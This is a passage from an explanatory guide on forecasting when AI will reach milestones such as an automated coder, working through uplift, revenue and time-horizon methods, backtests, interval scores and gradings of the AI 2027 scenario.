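All three forecasters combine the methods and give uplift the most weight. They think the uplift an AC would provide is clearer than the time horizon or revenue that would go with it.

### The coding-uplift calculation

Lifland and colleagues also give a simple version that needs only three numbers. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so they assume that the excess over 1 grows exponentially. If u₀ is today's uplift, u* is the uplift at the AC and D is the doubling time of the excess:

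AC date = today + D × log₂((u* − 1) ÷ (u₀ − 1))

Kokotajlo's medians in August 2026 were an uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and a target of 20. The uplift minus 1 must grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the AC arrives in May 2028.

Kokotajlo set his overall median for the AC at November 2027, one month earlier than the full model's, so the model's median was about December 2027. That is five months earlier than the simple calculation, even though the full model has a higher target, a median uplift of 32. With that target, the simple formula gives September 2028.

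The full model reaches the higher target sooner because the doubling time shrinks. Uplift rises faster than exponentially as AI takes over the last coding tasks that need people, and AI also speeds up the research that makes the next models better. If uplift goes from 2 to 32 in 16 months, its excess over 1 doubles every 3.2 months on average, instead of every five.

#### Which input matters most

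The table changes one of Kokotajlo's medians at a time.

| Input changed | New value | Doublings needed | AC date |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 4.2 | May 2028 |
| Uplift today | 1.04 | 8.9 | April 2030 |
| Uplift today | 1.2 | 6.6 | May 2029 |
| Uplift today | 4 | 2.7 | September 2027 |
| Doubling time | 3.5 months | 4.2 | November 2027 |
| Doubling time | 7 months | 4.2 | February 2029 |
| Uplift at the AC | 10 | 3.2 | December 2027 |
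| Uplift at the AC | 32 | 5.0 | September 2028 |

The target affects the estimated date least, since doubling it adds about one doubling time. The date is most sensitive to today's uplift. The values from 1.04 to 4 all come from studies or surveys, and they spread the date over 31 months. When uplift is close to 1, a small error in it is a large error in the excess over 1. Uplifts of 1.04 and 1.2 may feel much the same to an engineer, but the excess has to double more than twice to get from one to the other.

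### How well anyone knows the uplift

The low values come from METR's experiments. In early 2025, METR had experienced open-source developers do some tasks with AI and some without. AI made them about 20% slower, though they believed it had made them about 20% faster. A second experiment, begun that August, produced the estimates of 1.04 to 1.2. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes those results as unreliable and probably too low. Many developers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, so the experiment lost some of the developers AI helps most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and it couldn't reliably time people who ran several AI agents at once.

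The high value comes from surveys of Anthropic's staff, taken seven months apart, in which reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4. The excess over 1 grew twelvefold, or 3.6 doublings, so it doubled about every two months. Lifland and colleagues lengthen this to 3.5 months because the later survey was about Mythos Preview, which was ahead of Anthropic's usual trend. Kokotajlo chose five months, partly in deference to Lifland and to Ryan Greenblatt, who thought growth was slower.

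Lifland and colleagues argue that exaggeration by the staff affects the doubling time only if it has grown. That is correct if people overstate the excess by the same factor each time. But Kokotajlo's estimate of 2 is well below the reported 4. If the first survey was accurate and the second should have given 2, the excess doubled only twice. With the same correction for Mythos Preview, the doubling time becomes 6.3 months and the AC date moves to November 2028.

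The two surveys are also hard to compare. The first figure is a median from a group chosen from the 30 heaviest users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, while the second is a geometric mean from a poll of 130 people. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that a survey of model use cited in it provided little evidence about risk. METR objected to the survey's sample size, framing and coarse questions.

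#### Speed and value

METR surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the question. The difference arises because people use AI for extra tasks they would otherwise have skipped. If AI takes an hour to build a dashboard that would have taken a person two days, the speed-up is large, but the project may hardly benefit.

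Respondents put their value uplift at 1.3 in March 2025 and 2 in March 2026, so the excess over 1 doubled about every seven months. They expected uplift to reach only 2.5 by March 2027, which implies a doubling time of more than 20 months. Starting from March 2026, uplift would reach 20 in August 2028 at the past rate and in 2033 at the rate they expected. Most respondents don't work at AI companies, and few people who received the survey by email answered it. Still, the survey shows how much the date can change when the present uplift is exactly the same as Kokotajlo's and only the growth rate differs.

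#### Inferring uplift from code

Thomas Kwa of METR avoids self-reports by starting from how much code people produce. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If researchers used to spend half their time coding and AI helps with nothing else, a standard economic formula gives:

researcher uplift = (increase in code)^(share of time spent coding) = 8^0.5 = 2.8

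This estimate barely changes if coding becomes easier or harder to substitute for other research work. Kwa lowers it to about 2.5, mainly because AI probably speeds up unimportant code more than important code. If AI also writes nearly twice as many lines for the same function, the estimate falls to about 2.

The formula is much less informative about coding uplift, the quantity used in the AC calculation. Under the same assumptions, an eightfold increase in code is consistent with a coding uplift of about 5 if coding easily replaces other work, but 23 if it doesn't. An uplift of 23 would exceed Kokotajlo's target of 20, yet Anthropic still needed its engineers, so either the true uplift is lower than 23 or the target is too low.

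A reader's comment under the August post raises a related problem. If AI instantly did 95% of a company's coding and people still had to do the other 5%, the engineers would finish work 20 times as fast, but the company would finish nothing without them. Uplift alone therefore isn't enough to establish that an AC has arrived. Somebody also has to check whether AI can do the remaining work. The full model allows for a long tail of difficult coding tasks, but the three-number version doesn't.

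### Revenue

Revenue is easier to observe than uplift, and customers who pay for AI presumably find it useful. The AI Futures Project first made a very rough extrapolation from revenue. In December 2025, the frontier companies were earning about $20 billion a year, and their revenue was growing about fourfold annually. At that rate, it would reach $100 trillion, around the size of the world economy, by the end of 2031.

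The August model links revenue to capability instead of time. So far, the leading developer's revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 ECI points. At 15 points a year, that means tenfold growth each year, which matches Anthropic's record. Lifland and colleagues expect growth to slow and use a median of five- to sevenfold.

The date again depends on the revenue target. With revenue growing sixfold a year, the AC arrives in late November 2027 if the target is ten times the August 2026 level, and in March 2029 if it is 100 times that level. The past doesn't help much in choosing between these targets, because no company has ever had an AC.

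Revenue can also grow for reasons unrelated to capability, such as a developer raising prices or moving computers from research to serving customers. The leading developer's growth rate can jump when a faster-growing company takes the lead, much as Anthropic's rising share raised the combined growth rate in Todd's figures.

### Why agreement between the methods is weak evidence

With Kokotajlo's inputs, the three methods gave similar AC dates. He took this as some reason for more confidence, because he had guessed the inputs before calculating the results. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that its forecasters may still have chosen inputs that confirmed their existing views. They tried to set their inputs before looking at results, but Lifland saw the output of the simple uplift model before setting his uplift inputs.

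The methods also share most of their calculation. Each sets its own requirement, but the same simulation determines when effective compute reaches it. Suppose the three methods put the AC 18, 20 and 22 ECI points away. At 15 points a year, the dates are 14, 16 and 18 months away. If progress slows to 10 points a year, the dates are 22, 24 and 26 months away. The methods would still nearly agree, but all three original dates would have been about eight months too early.

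Averaging the dates from several methods reduces the error less when the methods' errors are correlated, as with correlated progress rates. If each method's date has a standard deviation of 12 months, the average of three has a standard deviation of 7 months when the errors are independent, but 11 months when their correlation is 0.8.

Changing the forecaster makes a larger difference than changing the method. In August, using the same model and then adjusting for what it leaves out, the three forecasters gave these dates for the AC:

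| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Their medians differ by more than two years. Progress also looked very different by revenue than by uplift in an earlier comparison with the *AI 2027* scenario. Revenue was at 80% of the predicted level and uplift at 17%, according to Second Thoughts, a blog about AI.

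Lifland and Halstead both moved their dates later than the model's to allow for mistakes that nobody has found yet. Lifland also worries about a shortage of training data, because the model assumes that data improve as fast as algorithms do. Halstead suspects that unreliable judgement and poor alignment could hold AI back even if its technical skill keeps improving. Halstead lowered the model's 70% chance of an AC by January 2030 to 60%. All the forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development.

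### The November update

The forecasts changed sharply less than three months later, in response to METR's report on Anthropic. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) takes from that report a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI alone. Even with Kokotajlo's inputs, the August model had given less than a 4% chance of such a large speed-up by November.

The update focuses on a later milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR). This is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than employ the best human ones without AI. The forecasters now expect it in 2027, assuming no deliberate slowdown. In August, Kokotajlo had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029, and Lifland's median had been about 2030. They used several methods:

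| Method | SAR date |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only simulations with a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI | February 2027 |
| Steady improvement in research taste, the skill of choosing and interpreting experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Growth in the uplift that each extra ECI point brings | July or December 2027 |
| Trend in how much of its research Anthropic automates | Late 2027 |
| Exponential growth in self-reported uplift | Mid-2028 |

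Uplift, the measure the forecasters preferred in August, now gives the latest date. It leaves out the extra speed from automation, which would make the date too late, but it relies on self-reports, which could make the date too early. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic's staff reported a 12-fold productivity gain in October, double the figure they gave a few months before.

Most of these methods depend on METR's estimate for one company. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that this estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other developers.

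The uplift formula shows roughly how much this matters. Under a rule from Greenblatt that Kwa cites, the pace of research for a given amount of compute rises with researcher uplift to the power of 0.55, so a 1.7-fold pace requires a researcher uplift of 2.6. If people spend half their time coding and AI helps only with that, coding uplift is 2.6 squared, or about 7. With a coding uplift of 7 in November 2026 and Kokotajlo's other two inputs, the estimated date for the AC is July 2027.

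If the overall acceleration is 1.4 and AI accounts for 80% of it, as METR estimates, AI raises the pace only 1.3-fold. The same steps then give a coding uplift of 2.7 and an AC date of April 2028, almost unchanged from August. The case for a much earlier AC date therefore depends on using Anthropic's own acceleration. That is right if Anthropic leads the field and its faster pace lasts, but not if much of the acceleration came from catching up.

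Outsiders can't settle this from the redacted report. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Ajeya Cotra of METR wants far more concrete evidence, and of better quality. Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, also thinks the forecasters may have moved too far, and puts the chance of an SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

When Lifland and colleagues also require the simulations to match a second measurement, a 1.2-fold speed-up from AI in May 2026, the model's SAR date moves to after February 2027. Many of the simulations that reach a 1.7-fold speed-up by November were growing faster than the two measurements together allow.

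## Checking a schedule against events and correcting it

A finished schedule is a set of predictions. The forecaster can test it straight away against milestones with known dates, but has to wait for events to test the rest.

### Hiding known dates

A backtest takes six steps:

1. Choose a cut-off date and remove everything learned after it.
2. Estimate the hidden dates, with an 80% interval for each.
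3. Subtract each real date from its estimate. A positive error means that the estimate was too late.
4. Average the errors with their signs to find any bias, and without their signs to find their typical size.
5. Count how many intervals contain the real date, and note on which side the others missed.
6. Move the cut-off and repeat.

The first step is easy to get wrong. METR's Time Horizon 1.1 scores for 2023 models did not exist until January 2026, so a backtest that uses them to forecast 2025 relies on information nobody had at the time. The last step guards against a lucky or unlucky cut-off. When Epoch AI compared eight curves, it moved the cut-off forward one result at a time, while Ho and colleagues used a single cut-off that they deliberately made difficult.

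The hidden dates should resemble the ones the forecaster needs to estimate. To test interpolation, the forecaster hides a date between two anchors and keeps the later anchor. To test extrapolation, the forecaster hides everything after the cut-off. The two kinds of error need separate averages because they can cancel out. In the earlier test of even spacing on METR's data, the estimates for the four dates between the anchors were more than three months too early on average, and the estimate for the one date beyond them was almost five months too late. Averaged together, the five estimates were less than two months too early, which makes the bias look small.

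### Milestones that have not arrived

Some milestones will not have happened yet when the forecaster checks the schedule. Leaving them out makes the schedule look too slow, because the check then includes milestones that came early but omits those that are late.

Suppose a forecaster predicted five milestones for June 1, 2026. Three arrived on the first of March, April and May, so those estimates were three, two and one months late. The other two had not arrived by December 1, so those estimates were at least six months early. The schedule was two months too late on average for the three milestones that arrived, but at least 1.2 months too early on average across all five.

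The forecast for a milestone also changes as time passes without it. In August 2026, Kokotajlo gave the AC a 10% chance of arriving by January 2027 and a 50% chance by November 2027. If January passes without it, the chance that it arrives by November falls to (50 − 10)/90, or 44%, even if nothing else has changed. If November passes too, the new median is the date by which the AC originally had a 75% chance of arriving.

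### What five milestones can show

If an 80% interval is right, it contains the real date four times out of five. With five independent milestones, the chance that exactly k intervals contain the date is:

P(k) = [5! / (k!(5 − k)!)] × 0.8^k × 0.2^(5−k)

The table compares correct 80% intervals with intervals that really contain the date 50% or 95% of the time.

| Intervals that contain the date | If the true rate is 50% | If it is 80% | If it is 95% |
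|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3% | 33% | 77% |
| 4 | 16% | 41% | 20% |
| 3 | 31% | 20% | 2% |
| 2 | 31% | 5% | 0.1% |
| 1 or 0 | 19% | 0.7% | under 0.1% |

If at most one of five 80% intervals contains the actual date, that is strong evidence that the intervals are too narrow, since correct ones would do so badly less than 1% of the time. Five hits are much weaker evidence that the widths are right. Intervals with a true hit rate of only 55% would produce five hits one time in 20, and intervals that are far too wide would usually produce five. Distinguishing a true hit rate of 80% from one of 60% with reasonable confidence takes about 35 milestones, more than most AI schedules contain.

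AI milestones are rarely independent, because a change in the pace of progress shifts all their dates. If five well-calibrated 80% intervals always succeeded or failed together, the chance of missing all five would be 20%, compared with 0.03% if they were independent. Five milestones that all arrive before their intervals, or all after, may therefore reflect a single mistake about the rate of progress.

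A forecaster can always get more hits by widening the intervals. The interval score removes that incentive. For an 80% interval, it is:

score = width + 10 × distance by which the date falls outside

Lower is better. A 12-month interval that misses by two months scores 32, which beats a 40-month interval that contains the date.

### Grading AI 2027

The *AI 2027* scenario gave dates and numbers for AI progress through 2027, and its writers have graded it repeatedly. Their measure is the pace multiplier, which is observed progress divided by the progress that the scenario predicted for the same period. It turns the old schedule into a new one:

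new date = start + planned interval ÷ pace multiplier

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project estimated that progress was running at roughly 70 to 90% of the scenario's pace. It inferred that the AC would arrive in mid-2027 at 75% of the scenario's pace, and Kokotajlo added that it would arrive in early 2028 at 60%. A footnote calculates the 75% case from a start of 2025.25 (April 1, 2025, about when the scenario came out) and the scenario's AC date of 2027.0, which are 21 months apart.

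| Pace multiplier | Corrected interval | AC date |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 23 months | mid-March 2027 |
| 75% | 28 months | August 1, 2027 |
| 70% | 30 months | October 1, 2027 |
| 60% | 35 months | March 1, 2028 |

Recalculating confirms both published dates, though August 1 is late for "mid-2027". The dates depend on measuring from when the scenario was published. Someone who measured from mid-August 2026 would stretch only the four and a half months left before January 2027 and get an AC in mid-February, ignoring the shortfall in progress that had already built up.

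The corrected date also depends on the planned date. In the central path of the project's 2025 model, a superhuman coder, a somewhat stronger milestone than the AC, arrives in March 2027. At 75% of the planned pace, it would arrive in late October 2027.

#### What one average hides

AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) was the first grading and gave about 65%. The table shows some of the measures behind that figure and the AC date each would give on its own. The percentages for SWE-bench Verified and valuation are rough calculations from the published numbers, and the uplift percentage comes from Second Thoughts.

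| Measure | Predicted | Observed | Pace | AC date at that pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% time horizon, against the model's central path | | | 104% | December 2026 |
| 80% time horizon, against the path first published | | | 66% | November 2027 |
| OpenAI's valuation | $500 billion in June 2025 | Reached by October 2025 | about 33% | mid-2030 |
| SWE-bench Verified | From 72% to 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% | 19% | 2034 |
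| Speed-up of AI software research | | | 17% | 2035 |

The dates span almost nine years. OpenAI's annualised revenue was ahead of the scenario, at about $20 billion against a predicted $18 billion.

The 65% figure also depends on how the graders averaged. They averaged within categories first, because seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power. Averaging the 15 predictions directly gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Using 84% instead of 65% in the formula moves the AC from December 2027 to May 2027.

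As with progress rates, averaging the multipliers gives an earlier date than averaging the dates. The mean of 104% and 17% is about 60%, which gives an AC in early 2028, but the midpoint of the two dates is in 2031. Neither average is a good estimate, because the measures are not equally relevant. OpenAI's valuation could stall for years without delaying an AC. If a milestone needs several abilities, its date depends on the slowest of them.

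Two of the low or conflicting scores come from the schedule itself. The two time-horizon figures use the same measurements, but the project originally published a graph with an error, so a forecaster should save the exact numbers behind a schedule, not just a chart.

The uplift score is low mainly because the starting estimate was too high. One of the scenario's writers explained in a comment on the AI Futures Project's blog that the estimate predated METR's study, which found that AI slowed experienced developers down. The writers' later estimate for the end of 2025 was about the same as their original estimate for the start of that year.

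Such a score can be misleading. Suppose a schedule has AI speeding up work by 20% at the start of a year and 40% at the end, but later evidence puts the real figures at 5% and 20%. Measured from the schedule's mistaken 20% start, progress was zero. But the speed-up actually doubled twice, when the schedule had it doubling once. The schedule's level therefore needs correcting downwards and its growth rate upwards.

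#### How the grades changed

The February grading also stretched the rest of the scenario. In *AI 2027*, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. At 65% of that pace, this would take from late 2027 to mid-2029, and the formula gives the same dates. The graders then shifted the period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030 because they expected computing power and research staff to grow more slowly. A single multiplier can't account for a slowdown like that because it stretches every part of the schedule equally.

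The rise from 65% in February to 70–90% in August came partly from changes in the grading method. Between the two dates, the graders dropped some old predictions, including the one for SWE-bench Verified, and began estimating public and internal uplift separately. They would need to apply the August method to the February data to find out how much the pace had changed.

A schedule's good grade on one measure can also get worse without any slowdown in progress, if the schedule predicts that progress will accelerate. The central path, graded at 104% in February, predicts an 80% time horizon of about three working weeks, or 120 hours, by the end of 2026. GPT-6 Astra's 50% horizon was about 40 hours in September. If its 80% horizon is four to six times shorter, as Kwa and colleagues found for earlier models, it is 7 to 10 hours. Growth at the 3.6-month doubling time in METR's November update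 would bring that to 14 to 21 hours by the end of the year. Measured in doublings since April 2025, that is about 65 to 72% of the predicted progress. Naam finds a larger shortfall on OpenAI's own research tasks.

In November, Lifland and colleagues calculated that the speed-up from AI at Anthropic was five months ahead of *AI 2027*. By that measure, progress matched the scenario's April 2027, three months after the formula's date for AC. But The Indian Express reports that human researchers still controlled the work at Anthropic, so AC had not arrived, even though it was supposed to come before the speed-up.

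### Cotra's forecast for 2026

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra published a forecast on Planned Obsolescence for the longest 50% time horizon at the end of the year. The median was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of a value below about 15 hours and a 20% chance of one above about 40. Because the forecast includes a range as well as a median, it can be scored more fully than most. Within weeks, Cotra raised the year-end guess to more than 100 hours because Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of 12 hours.

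The original range implied only about a 1% chance of a horizon above 100 hours, if the probabilities followed a bell curve with horizon length measured in doublings.

Cotra changed the assumed rate as well as the starting point. Going from Opus 4.5's five hours in November 2025 to 24 hours at the end of 2026 requires a doubling every 178 days. Starting again from Opus 4.6 at that rate gives 43 hours at the end of the year. Reaching 100 hours by then requires a doubling every 108 days.

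Later measurements support the faster rate. By May, METR's result for the early Mythos Preview was above the bottom of Cotra's range, and Astra matched the top almost four months before the end of the year. At the rate found by Kinniment and colleagues, models passed 24 hours in about mid-June, so Cotra's median was roughly six and a half months too late. Projecting from Astra's level at the same rate gives about 85 hours by December 31, so the revised guess of 100 hours was much closer, though possibly a little too high. That gap is too small to matter, because METR changed its tasks during the year and Astra's score is uncertain.

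Cotra also gave a reason the rate could keep rising. A month-long software project usually splits into smaller pieces, whereas a one-hour debugging task is hard to divide. If AI agents could reliably do 80-hour tasks and hand work to one another, they might keep making progress on projects of any length. Cotra doubted that this would fully work, since dividing a six-month project precisely enough might take two months.

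Cotra also gave a 10% chance that AI would fully automate AI research and development by the end of 2026. If this does not happen, it would hardly count against Cotra, but it would count more against someone who had said 50%. The odds between the two forecasters would shift by a factor of 0.9/0.5, or 1.8, in Cotra's favour.

### Experts and superforecasters

Experts can estimate dates for milestones that have no capability scale. For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) from April 20 to May 11.

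One question concerned artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the institute defined as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree such a system existed before 2100. Assuming that happens, the median forecast date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

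Experts gave an 80% chance of AGI this century and a 50% chance that it would arrive by 2050 if it arrives this century, so the overall chance by 2050 is only 40%. They also gave a 25% conditional chance by 2039, or about 20% overall. In November, by contrast, Lifland and colleagues gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. The definitions differ, and the expert panel answered months before METR's report on Anthropic, but neither difference seems large enough to explain the gap.

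#### Checking the panel's rates

The panel also forecast METR's 80% time horizon, so its answers can be compared with measurements. The longest measured horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median forecast for the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 among superforecasters. On May 8, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for the early Mythos Preview, so the horizon had nearly reached both year-end medians before the survey closed.

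The experts' median date for eight hours at 80% success was 2030. Calculating the rate of progress between the panel's own dates tests this forecast without waiting for any event. Going from 1.5 hours in April 2026 to 3.4 in December means doubling about every seven months. Reaching eight hours takes another 1.2 doublings. Even if "2030" means January 1, these would take three years, or about 29 months each, so progress would have to slow to a quarter of its earlier pace. Group medians can combine answers from different people, so it may be that no individual expert expected this slowdown, but a schedule based on those medians includes it. Astra's estimated 80% horizon of 7 to 10 hours suggests that models were already close to the milestone in September 2026.

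#### The panel's record

Earlier forecasts of AI progress in mathematics were also too slow. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with 80 experts and 89 superforecasters. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and experts in the field 8.6% (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025).

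*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), another of the institute's surveys, found that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. These are seven famous mathematical problems, each with a million-dollar prize. Claude and Levent Alpoge proved one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, in November 2026, as Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI #196*. If the chance were the same every year, 60% by 2040 would mean about 6% in the first year.

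These examples may exaggerate the bias, because surprising successes attract more attention than uneventful years. The tournament had 172 questions, so a few outcomes with a 2% chance could be expected to happen. A fair assessment would count every question, including those where AI fell short.

Some forecasts for 2025 were too high and others were too low. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* presents the results of a survey by the AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments. According to the AI Futures Project, respondents expected the best SWE-bench Verified score to reach 88% by the end of the year, but it reached 81%. They also underestimated the combined revenue of the leading AI companies by about half. Because they expected benchmark progress too early and revenue growth too late, moving all of a panel's dates by the same amount would make some of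 them less accurate.

A forecaster who uses only the median expert's interval also leaves out much of the spread in the panel's forecasts. Murphy and colleagues attribute about half of the variation to differences between experts and half to each expert's own uncertainty. The panel is most useful for broad milestones such as AGI, where measured trends don't apply directly. For milestones on a measured scale, the recent trend has done better.

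### When to change the rate

If a schedule has been wrong, the forecaster can move every date by the same amount or change the rate. With at least three checked milestones, a straight line helps to tell which is needed:

actual interval = a + b × planned interval

Here a is a delay that affects every milestone equally, and b is the factor by which the schedule needs to be stretched. Suppose the milestones were due after 6, 12 and 18 months. If they arrived after 9, 15 and 21 months, then a is three months and b is 1, so each date only needs to be three months later. If they arrived after 8, 16 and 24 months, then a is zero and b is about 1.33. In that case the errors are larger for later milestones, and the schedule should assume a rate of progress 25% lower.

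A misdated anchor, a longer delay before public release or a new version of a test can shift every date even if the rate of progress hasn't changed, so the forecaster should rule these out before revising the rate. A new version of a test can also stretch the scale, as Time Horizon 1.1 did, which changes the measured rate.

A change between one check and the next is another sign. *AI 2027*'s multiplier of 65% covered the nine months to the end of 2025, so reality had covered about 5.9 months of the scenario. At 75%, it had covered 12.4 months by mid-August 2026. It therefore covered 6.5 months of the scenario in the last seven and a half, a pace of 87%. The two gradings used different methods, so 87% is only a rough figure, but it makes a difference to the forecast:

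- Shifting the schedule by the four months already lost gives an AC in early May 2027.
- Continuing at the latest pace of 87% gives mid-June.
- Continuing at the average pace of 75% gives August 1.

Repeated revisions in the same direction also suggest that the assumed rate is wrong. Forecasts that use all available evidence should be about as likely to move later as earlier. The AI Futures Project's dates moved later during 2025, then earlier in April, August and November 2026. Three moves in the same direction would happen by chance a quarter of the time, so they are weak evidence unless other evidence supports them, such as METR's finding that Anthropic's pace had changed.

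The AI Futures Project had already changed its rate in April. It reports that Kokotajlo cut the estimated doubling time of the time horizon from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut it to 4.5, after METR revised its test and measured several new models. Kokotajlo's change makes a milestone two doublings away three months earlier, and a milestone ten doublings away 15 months earlier. After a change like this, the forecaster has to recalculate every date beyond the last anchor and should rerun the backtest with the new rate.
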